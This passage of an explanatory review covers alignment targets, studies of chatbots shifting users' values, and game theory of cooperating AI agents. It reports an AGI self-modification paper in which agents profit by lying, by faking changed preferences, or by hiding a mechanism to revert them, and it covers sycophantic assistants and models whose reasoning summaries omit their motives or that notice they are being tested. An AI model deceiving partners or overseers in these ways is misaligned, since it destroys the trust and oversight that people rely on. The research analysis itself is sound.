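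- Empowerment means that the less certain the assistant is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Two of these constraints do little to protect Alice. Reassured Alice looks back on the fast food with pleasure, so the plan passes reflective endorsement, as it does the final standard. The plan may even improve her inner coherence, because once she no longer wishes to be healthy, her craving for fast food has no such wish to conflict with. The formula measures disagreement between layers but does not specify which layer should change.

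Epistemic integrity would rule out an assistant that soothed Alice with false claims about nutrition, but not one that distracted her from her worries. Bounded influence would rule out the second assistant only if someone set the limit low enough. The proposed measure of influence compares the average preferences under the assistant with the average under the baseline. If an assistant were equally likely to push a person to either of two opposite extremes, the average would stay the same and the measure would register no influence.

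Kanwal and Tran have not tested their framework, and they leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. The framework usefully divides the question of which Alice should judge into several smaller ones, but these still need answers. Their suggestion that the requirements should grow with a system's influence is easier to apply, since a calculator would have no requirements to meet and a companion that remembers years of conversations would have many.

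### Roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and may have no settled preference between things they value in different ways. Behaviour is also a poor guide to preferences without a good model of how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that the same behaviour could come from someone pursuing a set of goals or from someone systematically working against the opposite goals. If Alice orders fast food whenever she is tired, an assistant can't tell from her orders alone whether her preferences have changed or she is acting against them.

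Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system doing a narrow task follow the standards of that task. A general assistant would instead aim to be a good assistant, by standards that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed to. Those standards might require it to remind Alice of her original request, ask whether she has changed her mind, and respect her answer. The assistant would have no reason to try to change her mind, because it would no longer be scored on her satisfaction.

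This proposal avoids adding up the satisfaction of different selves, and it resembles how people judge human helpers. But the people who negotiate the standards must still decide what a good assistant does when Alice changes her mind every evening and regrets it every morning, and AI systems may already have influenced those people's preferences. The proposal's main advantage is that people can debate and revise a standard openly, whereas a training method can favour one of Alice's selves without anyone noticing.

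### When people adapt in return

So far the assistant has changed Alice, but people also change how they behave because an assistant exists. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual way of building AI systems for this reason. Developers train a model on fixed data, adjust it against a frozen reward model (a program trained to predict human ratings and then left unchanged), and test it on fixed benchmarks. The data, reward model and benchmarks don't respond to the system, but people, institutions and other AI systems do once it is in use, so good results in training may not last.

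In one of the paper's scenarios, junior doctors in radiology learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, while senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise. Both groups then confirm more of the system's suggestions, and the system learns from those confirmations. Its measured agreement with doctors could rise while they get worse at catching its errors. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the more aggressively a system exploits people's habits, the more reason people have to change those habits, which undermines the system's success.

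The paper calls for tests with participants who adapt, for institutions as part of the design, and for systems that preserve people's ability to act for themselves. Its case against fixed tests is persuasive, although it relies on scenarios and earlier research and doesn't measure how large the gap usually is. Training with adaptive participants also carries a risk, as the Alice example shows. An assistant trained against a frozen model of worried Alice would encourage her. If it trains with an Alice who adapts, and its score is her satisfaction at the time, it can learn to reassure her instead. Adaptive participants are therefore safer for testing an assistant than for rewarding it, unless the reward also penalizes changing them.

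### Evidence that assistants change people

Several experiments from 2026 show that conversations with current AI systems can shift what people say they value or prefer. None of these systems learned from the people it was influencing, so the experiments don't test whether training rewards systems for causing such shifts.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text by the same models. The researchers told the models not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more priority to values that serve personal interests, relative to values that govern relations with others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's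 scale, a small to medium effect, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI.

A lasting shift in this direction might lower people's concern weights, but a questionnaire about values doesn't measure whether people would give up a payoff for someone else. The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such changes after short conversations with a chatbot that steered people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgments. Rahman and colleagues report that five-minute chats of this kind shifted judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

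Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

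The sizes of the groups suggest that most of that gap came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. About 68% of those who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, and that share rose by only two or three points. Among those who talked to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Some of the change may reflect learning rather than new preferences, because people rated the AI as more supportive after the conversation than they had expected.

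Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is better evidence of lasting change than a choice made minutes after a chat. But the study only compares kinds of conversation, because it had no group that didn't use ChatGPT.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people that compared an AI instructed to agree with users against one instructed to stay neutral. People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the agreeable AI narrowed the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Its users also rated their satisfaction with their social lives lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 among users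 of the neutral AI. Both effects are small, and the time people spent with others did not change.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels and choose which to keep talking to. The agreeable AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objective advice. A company that trained its assistant on which conversations people want to continue would be applying something close to the real-time standard, and would probably end up with an agreeable assistant.

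## Choosing preferences for AI agents that meet other agents

An assistant that serves one person still has to deal with other people's assistants, and its designer must decide how much weight to give them. Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game shows that making each agent's aims nearly right is not enough. In the game, two agents each choose a quality level, and the users get the lower of the two. Each agent's utility is that lower quality plus a bonus of 4 if it made the lower choice or 2 if they tied, so its utility never differs from what the users want by more than 4.

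Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose level q. Matching the partner gives q + 2. Going one level lower reduces the quality to q − 1 but earns the full bonus, which gives q + 3. Going higher than the partner earns no bonus. Starting from 7, the agents therefore undercut each other until both are at 0, where each scores 2 instead of the 9 it would score if both stayed at 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up at 0.

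A much smaller bonus can have the same effect. If neighbouring levels are d apart, an agent gains by undercutting whenever the bonus exceeds 2d. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* uses levels from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and a bonus of 22. Two agents at 100 score 111 each, but either can score 112 by dropping to 90, and both end at 0 with a score of 11. With steps of 1, a bonus of 2.1 would be enough. With small enough steps, the agents' aims can therefore be arbitrarily close to the users' and the collapse still happens.

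A little concern for each other would help more. In Conitzer's version, an agent that undercuts gains 1 and lowers its partner's payoff by 21, so 100 becomes an equilibrium if each agent puts a weight above 1/21 on the other's payoff, although both choosing 0 is still an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld also suggest reading the game as one where each agent serves its own group of people perfectly and the two groups' interests conflict slightly. Everybody then gets poor service even though neither designer has made a mistake.

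### Preferences as commitments

A principal is the person or company for whom an agent acts. A principal can gain by choosing an agent whose preferences differ from its own, because other agents react to what they expect that agent to do. Economists call this strategic delegation, and John Vickers analysed it in 1985 for firms and their managers.

Suppose a selfish principal sends an agent to move second in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent is also selfish, a selfish first mover expects it to defect, so both defect and the principal gets 1. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 does worse, because the first mover can defect and leave it with 0. But if the first mover knows it faces the conditional agent with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, it will cooperate, and the principal gets 3. The principal is still just as selfish, but it gains because its agent can credibly promise to return cooperation,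 which the principal itself would not have done.

Ill will can also be profitable. In Huck, Müller and Normann's two-firm experiment, each unit earns 24 minus the firms' total output. Suppose each firm's owner lets an agent choose its output, and the agents choose at the same time, knowing each other's preferences. If both agents maximise their own firm's profit, each produces 8 units and each owner earns 64. If one agent instead puts a weight of −1 on the other firm's profit, it produces 12 units whatever its rival does. The rival's best reply is 6, so the spiteful agent's owner earns 72 and the other owner earns 36.

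If both owners send such agents, the firms produce 24 units between them and earn nothing. If each owner instead chooses the best weight against the other's choice, both settle on −1/3 and earn 54 each. Both would earn more if neither could choose its agent's preferences, though their customers benefit from the lower price.

### What delegation games measure

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) examines how well principals fare with the agents they have, leaving aside how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coastal road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. This is a failure of cooperation,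 because they would average 4 by splitting up. If a passenger would have preferred the coast, there is also a failure of control, because the car is not pursuing what its passenger wants.

Either failure can come from the wrong preferences or from a lack of skill. That gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
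- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to the best reply to what the others do.
- Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with the welfare of all the agents together.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents manage to close, whether through communication, contracts or norms.

For the prisoner's dilemma with selfish principals, the alignment formulas that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments give these values:

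| Concern weight of both agents | Individual alignment | Collective alignment | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 3 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 makes each agent's preferences less like its principal's but triples the principal's payoff. Raising it further, to 1, reduces individual alignment again without increasing the payoff in this game.

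Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can come close to the worst possible result even if every agent is perfectly aligned and capable on its own. This can happen even with near-perfect collective alignment, as in the service-quality game when the steps between levels are small. If agents score perfectly on every measure except collective alignment, the only guarantee is that no principal could do better without another doing worse. Agents that maximise their combined utility will favour the agent whose utility function puts the most at stake, so a principal might gain from an agent that exaggerates its stakes. If collective alignment is perfect too, all the principals want the same outcome and get it.

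In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues varied each of the four measures in turn, holding the other three at 0.9. Principals did better as any of the measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from a sample of outcomes, because outcomes from agents of fixed skill do not show what more skilful agents would have achieved. But the estimates used the agents' true utilities, which an auditor of a real system would first have to infer.

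### An agent that rewrites its own preferences

A sufficiently advanced agent might choose its own preferences. Theorists usually expect such an agent to protect its goals. If it wants paperclips, it will judge any change to its goals by the number of paperclips that result, so it will refuse to start wanting thumbtacks instead. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. An AGI should change its utility function if it expects the change to leave it better off, as judged by its current one. That will usually require that the AGI cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly see its utility function. Pretending to have changed would be even better for the AGI, but others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

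Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has visibly changed its preferences so that it can't tolerate a share below $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. An AGI could also protect itself from blackmail by coming to hate giving in to it. It would then have to distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining and from ordinary sales, such as a barista refusing to hand over a latte without $3.95.

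Building honesty into an agent is not always worthwhile. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AGI that cannot lie will say so when the castle is strong, so attackers will infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everybody knows that the AGI can lie, attackers learn nothing from what it says and only raid the fields. If the AGI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average when it cannot lie and 2 when everybody knows it can.

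The same flexibility can lead an agent to abandon what it originally valued. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared utility function values war at 10 and giving in at 15, so both give in. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although it chose each step freely.

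Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent should accept a later change to its preferences only if the change is also acceptable under its original utility function. This protects the original goal, but partners also worry that an agent could change its preferences, win their trust, and later revert through a mechanism it had hidden in its own code. The more partners fear this, the less an agent gains by changing. Miller and colleagues argue from imagined cases rather than experiments, so they show that self-modification could benefit an agent but not how often it would.

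### Threats, false kindness and false labels

Others can steer an agent's preferences even if the agent never rewrites itself. A partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting can exploit the learning agent that moves its concern weight a fifth of the way each round, and a partner that can choose the stakes can do more damage. For example, the partner could cooperate for ten rounds at ordinary stakes, which raises the agent's weight from 0.5 to 0.95, then multiply every payoff by 100 and defect. The agent cooperates for five more rounds before its weight falls below 1/3, and each time the partner takes 400 and the agent gets nothing. The partner gave up at most 1 per round by cooperating in the first ten. The agent would be safer if its weight moved in proportion to the stakes.

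Conditional preferences have a different weakness, because a partner can gain by claiming to be the kind of partner the agent favours. Even a constant positive weight on a partner's payoff gives that partner some leverage. For example, a partner could threaten to destroy 3 units of its own payoff unless an agent with λ = 0.5 hands over 1. If the agent believes the threat, giving in lowers its utility by 0.5 and refusing lowers it by 1.5. A selfish agent would ignore the threat because the partner's loss wouldn't affect its utility.

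Fixed preferences do not protect an agent that keeps learning after its release, because a partner can still steer its strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, illustrates this with two friends who want to attend a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. If one player always goes to Stravinsky, a learning partner is never rewarded for choosing Bach, so it learns to go to Stravinsky even though its tastes have not changed.

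### Constant values and adaptable norms

Agents often fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is fair, and a designer can make them flexible about that without changing how much they care about anyone. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between two joint projects and get nothing if they choose differently. The first project pays them 4 and 1, and the second pays 2 each. The first maximises their total payoff, the second maximises the payoff of the worse-off agent, and tossing a coin between the projects, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, maximises the product of their payoffs. Each of these is a reasonable standard of fairness. If two companies train their agents by different standards, the agents may never agree.

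*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* reports experiments with agents of this kind. One of the training methods is a form of tit for tat for complex games. The agent learns a cooperative strategy that serves a given standard of fairness, and another for punishing partners that deviate. Separately trained agents cooperated fairly well if they shared a standard and much worse if they did not. In a coin-collecting game, an agent sometimes mistakenly treated a partner with a different standard as a defector and punished it.

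A norm-adaptive agent has a list of acceptable standards. If its partner's behaviour fits another standard, the agent draws a new one from its list, and it punishes only what it still regards as defection. In the repeated choice between two outcomes, coordination failed only when the agents' lists shared no standard. Results improved even when only one agent was flexible, as long as its list included the other's standard.

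Flexible agents give their partners a reason to be stubborn, however. In the example with two projects, a flexible second agent settles for 1 when its partner is committed to the highest total. This is better than nothing, but the agent would have received 2 if the partner had yielded. An agent can avoid this only by giving up some cooperation. If the agents have different standards and each follows an equilibrium strategy based on its own, neither can receive more than it would have under whichever standard suits it less. In the example, the first agent can receive at most 2 and the second at most 1. The experiments also assume that agents know each other's rewards and that designers write the lists by hand.

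Agents can also keep selfish preferences and respond to each other's code. The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is of little use when two companies write different software. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program, which cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its partner's program and copies its action. Two of these programs always cooperate, and the 1% ensures that they don't simulate each other forever. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the program earns 0.99 on average, almost as much as it would by always defecting. This approach requires each side to be able to read the code that the other actually runs.

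### How three current models treat their copies

Language models already act as if they put weight on other models' payoffs, and the weight can depend on how someone describes the other model. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open model GLM 5.3. Each model read that it was one of many instances on a platform, that it earned credits by completing tasks, and that it had to pay 10 credits per round for upkeep. Any instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down for good. The model then made one of four choices:

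- It could let the other model have 40 credits or take some number itself. The number at which it was equally likely to choose either, divided by 40, is its concern weight.
- With only 9 credits left, it could take the 1 it needed to survive or give the other model 10,000.
- If the other model had only 9 credits, it could take 100 itself or let the other have the 1 it needed.
- It could keep the tasks it preferred, or accept worse ones so that the other model got better ones.

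The researchers described the other model in seven ways. It could be the model's own continuation, a fork of it, or an instance with the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) and a different history. Or it could be a different model, with or without a note that it had similar goals or similar capabilities, or one that spent its spare resources on video games. They also varied the setting:

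| Model | Choices stay private | Choices are public | Repeated evaluation, scored on average credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | weight of 1 for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals; less for others | gives others more credits and better tasks | much less cooperation with nearly everyone |
| GLM 5.3 | broadly similar, with some concern to keep any partner running | gives distant partners more credits and better tasks | less cooperation with everyone |
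| Claude Fable 5.1 | weight of about 1 for nearly everyone; accepts its own shutdown to benefit others | little change | favours credits for its own copies |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 credits in return, but almost never if a "fork" would. The two descriptions differed only in that label. Since a continuation and a fork are equally useful to the model, Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that the model cares about the other agent for that agent's own sake, and cares more the closer the agent seems. But the model may instead regard the continuation as itself, which would make accepting shutdown closer to self-interest than to altruism. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that the boundary between self and other is unclear for such systems.

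Publicity should affect a model's behavior only if the model cooperates for later gain. By that test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cooperate partly for that reason, while Fable 5.1 mostly does not. In this environment, Fable came close to a linear altruist with a fixed weight of 1, except that it was more willing to let the video-game player shut down. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved more like an agent whose preferences were conditional on a label that any partner could claim. Nobody in the experiment exploited the models, so it is unknown whether Fable would keep giving to a partner that only took.

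The models' written reasoning was not always a reliable guide to their motives. The researchers could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning, and most of its change under publicity came from answers that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. GPT-5.6 Sol supplies only summaries of its reasoning, and several of its changes in behaviour hardly appeared in them. The models also sometimes wrote that they were in a test or simulation. GLM did so in 19% of answers in the private setting and Fable in 4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 answers across all settings.

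Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter the models' behaviour, so the figures may not carry over to other situations. One estimate for Fable rests on only five answers because the model refused 43 of 48 requests. Perrault and Wilder offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying later models, which they expect to have more stable attitudes to other agents.

### Comparing the designs

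The designs differ in how well one can predict them, how easily others exploit them, how loyal they are to the principal and how easy they are to audit:

| Design | Predictability | Resistance to exploitation | Loyalty to the principal | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish on the principal's behalf | high | high | complete, but forgoes gains from trust | easy |
| Fixed positive weight | high | low | gives ground even to defectors | easy |
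| Conditional weight | high if the rule is clear | good, unless partners can fake what it responds to | good if partners know the rule | moderate |
| Dynamic weight | low without the full history | depends on speed and limits | may drift | hard |
| Fixed weight, adaptable norms | fairly high | yields to stubborn partners | depends on the list of norms | moderate |

An agent with a fixed weight is much easier to audit than one whose weight varies. For a fixed weight, an auditor only has to find the one point at which the agent starts to cooperate. A conditional agent needs a separate test for each kind of partner or conduct that might matter. An agent whose weight depends on its past may behave differently after every possible history, and there are already 1,024 possible histories after ten rounds in which one partner either cooperates or defects. An auditor who knows the agent's rule needs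 far fewer tests, but has to trust that the agent follows it.

When agents have different owners, a rule that depends on the other agent's conduct seems the best of these designs. It protects the principal from open defectors, and other agents can learn what it rewards. Rules based on identity are riskier because labels are easy to fake and, as GPT-5.6 Sol's treatment of forks suggests, a change of label can matter more than it should. But two agents that follow the conduct rule can remain hostile if each expects the other to defect, so the rule also needs a convention of cooperating first.

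A designer who wants an agent to learn from experience can limit how much its concern for others changes. If the learning agent's weight had been capped at 0.5, the partner that raised the stakes would have exploited it for two rounds instead of five. The designer could also let the agent revise its beliefs about each partner but fix the rule that turns those beliefs into concern. This provides much of the benefit of dynamic preferences and leaves the auditor with only one rule to check.

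### What buyers want

A design that is good for everyone may still not sell. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects most people and companies to choose an assistant that puts them first over one that puts the common good first. It also assumes that AI companies would avoid training agents to dislike inequality unless they faced outside pressure and agreed to do it together. Conitzer notes that self-driving cars that act for their owners may sell better, citing Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan.

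The objection is strongest against unconditional altruism, since nobody wants to pay for an agent that gets 0 while others take 4. It is weaker against conditional concern, because an agent that rewards cooperation gets its principal 3 instead of 1 if other agents can check what kind of agent it is. Even a selfish buyer then has a reason to want one. If other agents cannot check, a selfish agent is still the buyer's best choice in a single encounter.

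Caring about others also doesn't have to make an agent a poor negotiator. An agent with a weight of 0.5 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. When it divides a sum of money, though, it values each dollar it keeps at 1 and each dollar the other side gets at 0.5, so it keeps as much as it can for its principal. At a weight of 1, which Fable showed towards most partners, the agent would not care who got the money. However, Fable's credits were its own, and the experiment did not test how freely it would give away a customer's.

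Contracts or regulation could restrict the choice of agents where individual buyers would still choose ones that harm everyone, as the two owners did when they chose spiteful agents. But regulators should not require cooperation everywhere. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that society generally wants firms to compete on price, and that cooperation between pricing algorithms can amount to collusion. In the two-firm market, agents with a concern weight of 1 could each produce 6 units and earn their owner 72 instead of 64, at the customers' expense.
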